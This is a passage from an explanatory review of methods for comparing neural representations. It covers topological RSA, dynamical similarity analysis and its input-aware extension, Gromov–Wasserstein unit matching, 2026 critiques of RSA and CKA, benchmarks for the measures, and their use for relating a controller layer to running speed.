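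Topological RSA compresses the distances, but it did about as well as ordinary RSA in two tests by Lin and Kriegeskorte. They tried to identify eight brain regions in one person from the scans of 23 others, and a layer of an image-recognition network from nine other trained copies. When they added strong noise to the network distances, versions that kept more of the exact distances did better.

Analysts mainly use the method to test hypotheses about arrangement. For example, an analyst might predict that a layer arranges the phases of a stride in a closed loop, without predicting the loop's shape. A layer with most of its activity at the moment a paw lands would fit this prediction, though it could score poorly against an RDM with evenly spaced phases. The choice of conditions matters even more than in ordinary RSA, because leaving out a few phases can break the loop and change the shortest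 path between the phases that remain.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

None of these measures uses the order of events. In a conference paper on recurrent networks, Fakharian (2025) rejects CKA and Procrustes for this reason, since they treat activity over time as a fixed trajectory. Two layers may pass through the same patterns but follow different rules for moving between them.

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, compare the rules. Their dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) has three steps:

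1. **Add the recent past.** Each moment's pattern is joined to the patterns from several earlier moments, which can make a complicated nonlinear process almost linear.
2. **Fit a linear rule.** The analyst reduces these long lists to r numbers, v, and finds the matrix A that best predicts the next step, v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t).
3. **Compare the two rules.** The distance is d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖, where C ranges over all rotations and reflections.

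To see how DSA differs from RSA, suppose two units in one network trace a circle once per stride, and the conditions are four evenly spaced phases of the stride. In a second network, the same loop is stretched tenfold in one direction. The RSA score between the two layers is 0.00, but the DSA distance is 0, which means identical, because DSA's second step gives all retained directions equal variance. Now suppose both networks trace the same circle, one at 4 strides per second and the other at 5. The RSA score is 1.00, but the DSA distance is 0.18 because, at 50 time steps per second, one pattern turns by 28.8° per step and the other by 36°.

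Ostrow and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in trained or simulated networks. They trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve the task in the same way, with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. The networks clustered by architecture under Procrustes but were all nearly identical under DSA.

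In the other test, three kinds of network gathered evidence for a decision. One settled into one of two states, one could hold any value along a line, and one drifted back to a single resting state. Ostrow and colleagues chose the inputs so that all three kinds had indistinguishable average trajectories. DSA separated them almost perfectly and Procrustes did not. DSA could do so because the networks were noisy, and how a network recovers from a small disturbance reveals the rule it follows. Averaging over behaviours, as in the virtual rodent study, would have removed that information.

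The analyst must choose the number of past moments and the value of r. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, a 2024 paper that proposes an alternative distance for noisy activity, notes that the delay can be difficult to tune. Ostrow and colleagues recommend choosing the settings by how well the fitted rule predicts the activity, and using DSA alongside measures of shape.

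A bigger problem for moving bodies is that DSA ignores the network's input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, note that two similar systems may look different if different inputs drive them. The same policy layer could appear to follow two rules just because the rat runs on flat ground in one recording and over hills in the other. Their extension includes the input s:

v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t) + B s(t)

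The comparison then has one term for the layer's own dynamics (A) and another for how input enters it (B). *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applied this to networks that learned by trial and error, with the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward as inputs. But in a controller, the layer's activity helps determine the next sensory input. If activity and input are closely correlated, the fit cannot reliably separate A from B, just as a regression cannot separate the effects of speed and stride frequency when they always change together.

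Researchers also dispute whether DSA compares the right thing. Two systems follow the same rule if the states of the first can be relabelled as states of the second so that taking a step in the first and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step in the second. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove in *Beyond DSA* that a rotation between the fitted matrices is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because many valid relabellings do not correspond to rotations and some rotations do not correspond to any relabelling. Two systems can therefore follow different rules despite a small DSA distance, or the same rule despite a large one.

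Their alternative starts from candidate relabellings. For each candidate, the analyst computes the matrix P that it implies for the measurements, then finds the smallest value of

‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖

where F and G are the fitted matrices of the two systems. In tests on a simple one-variable equation with a known relabelling, this recognised equivalent systems that DSA did not. However, Godara and colleagues gave the method a family of candidates that included the correct one, and nobody knows how to choose such a family for a layer of 128 units. DSA can also work where the proof offers no guarantee. When Ostrow and colleagues strongly deformed a ring-shaped network without breaking the ring, the distance stayed close to zero, and it jumped when they cut the ring open.

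### Two criticisms from 2026

RSA, CKA and Procrustes all ignore how a layer divides the work among its units, since a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested what this can hide. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a second training goal to some of them, which pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. With 20 networks of each kind, the average similarities were:

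| Measure | Among ordinary networks | Specialised against ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure describes each unit by its responses to the stimuli and computes the distances between units instead of between conditions. It then looks for the matching of units, π, that makes the two tables of distances agree best:

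GW = √[min Σ |Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ|² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ]

Cᵢₖ is the distance between units i and k in one layer, Dⱼₗ is the distance between units j and l in the other, and πᵢⱼ is how much of unit i the matching assigns to unit j. The similarity in the table is 1 minus a normalised form of this distance.

The first three measures missed the specialisation largely because of what they ignore. More interestingly, the networks also behaved differently on strongly blurred digits, where the specialised ones were right 28.2% of the time and the ordinary ones 31.8%. The difference is small, and the extra training goal might have caused it in some other way. In recordings from the mouse visual system, DSA was also largely insensitive to whether a sample of neurons covered all the functional groups or only a few.

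Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA and CKA describe how well a population can be read out, not how it is organised. They do not conclude that the measures are invalid. For a controller, the organisation would matter in a silencing experiment. Silencing the units most active in rearing might leave running intact if separate units served the two behaviours, but would disrupt both if every unit served both.

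In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) raise a different objection, that RSA and CKA depend on how many units share a feature. For Euclidean distances, 100 identical copies of a unit have the same effect as one unit multiplied by ten. Replacing unit 2 of the example layer with 100 copies of itself would therefore lower the RSA score for speed from 0.94 to 0.18. A linear readout can divide its weight among the copies and produce the same output as before. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that two networks with the same features can have arbitrarily different RDMs.

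Whether the number of copies matters depends on noise, as it does for the size of an activation. If each copy has independent noise, averaging 100 of them reduces the noise to a tenth. In a layer without internal noise, the objection is sound. Yamins and Nayebi describe corrections that remove the effect of duplication and leave a core geometry. They add that an electrode that happens to oversample one type of neuron distorts brain recordings in the same way.

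Their main theorems give more reason for optimism. If a linear map relates two networks at two neighbouring layers, and the task requires all the units of the first of these layers, then the units of that layer must match one to one, apart from scale. For "minimal" networks, which have no redundant units, a match at the output implies a match at the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi infer that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks, once the analyst has corrected RSA and CKA for duplication. They also prove that a nearly perfect linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit.

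Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is not yet known whether real networks are minimal enough. Data they cite from Soni and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure still matters in practice. Across a collection of models compared with brains, RSA scores correlated at 0.73 with scores from penalised linear regression and at 0.64 with CKA scores. Yamins and Nayebi also predict that regression will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA when all the networks perform well. Bo and colleagues had found the reverse, but their collection included many untrained or weak networks.

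### How have researchers tested the measures?

Testing a measure requires pairs of networks whose true similarity is known. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different starting weights and assumed that each layer should be most similar to the same layer in another copy. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with about 15% at most for the versions of CCA. This result helped make CKA popular.

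*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) judged measures by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. CKA often missed the removal of low-variance directions that a readout needed, and CCA was too sensitive to differences between random seeds. The older Procrustes distance did surprisingly well overall, though no measure passed every test.

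A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether similar layers lead to similar accuracy or similar individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can distinguish networks that differ by design, for example because some rely on a shortcut in the data. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses this benchmark to test new measures and describes performance as "very task-dependent".

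The benchmark's tests of accuracy and predictions compare ten trained copies of each network, which make 45 pairs. Like the distances in an RDM, these pairs are not independent, because each copy appears in nine of them, so small differences between measures mean little. The benchmark also includes no networks that control a body, and its tests compare networks with one another instead of with a measured variable, so a measure that scores well may still be a poor way to decide whether a layer tracks speed or posture.

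### Can anything settle which measure is right?

Grujičić argues that this disagreement affects what a match tells us about the mechanism. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, while Euclidean distance counts it, so a match under each supports a different claim. Researchers often choose between them without evidence about whether the system uses response strength, so one network can seem to support two incompatible accounts of the brain.

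This is a good objection to concluding from a high similarity score that two systems work in the same way. Grujičić suggests testing whether a measure's scores predict how similarly the systems perform, including the kinds of errors they make. He considers intervening on the activity the best test. The accuracy and prediction tests in *ReSi* are a version of the first suggestion.

In a simulated animal, an analyst can test, for example, whether the overall strength of a layer's activity matters by multiplying the layer's whole pattern by 1.2 and watching the motor commands. If the commands hardly change, then correlation and cosine distance, which ignore overall strength, are leaving out something that has little effect on movement. If the animal speeds up, they are leaving out something that helps control its speed.

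The objection has less force when the question determines which differences matter. Lin and Kriegeskorte, for example, recommend topology mainly for hypotheses about topology. A researcher should ignore linear changes that a readout could undo when asking whether the next layer could read speed from this one, but not when asking whether speed dominates the layer, because that depends on the relative size of the activity. If the question is whether two controllers generate a gait by the same rule, the order of events matters and the exact shape of the loop does not.

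### Comparing a layer with speed

Most of these measures were designed to compare two populations of units. Speed is a single number at each moment, so some of them change their meaning or stop working:

| Measure | Can it compare a layer with speed? |
|---|---|
| CCA | Yes, but it becomes a linear probe and needs testing on new episodes |
| Linear CKA | Yes, as a measure of how far speed dominates the layer |
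| Procrustes | Only if the hypothesis is that the layer carries little besides speed |
| Topological RSA | Yes, for a prediction about which conditions are neighbours |
| DSA | It gives a number, but not one that shows the layer tracks speed |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity between units | No, because a single variable has no distances between units |

DSA can score a layer against a single variable because the two fitted rules only need to have the same r, and the variable's recent past can supply enough values. But DSA fits each rule separately and ignores which moments in the two recordings correspond. A layer recorded from one galloping rat could therefore match the speed of another rat galloping at the same rhythm, even though the layer contains no information about the second rat. Testing whether a layer follows speed from moment to moment requires a measure that keeps the two recordings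 aligned.
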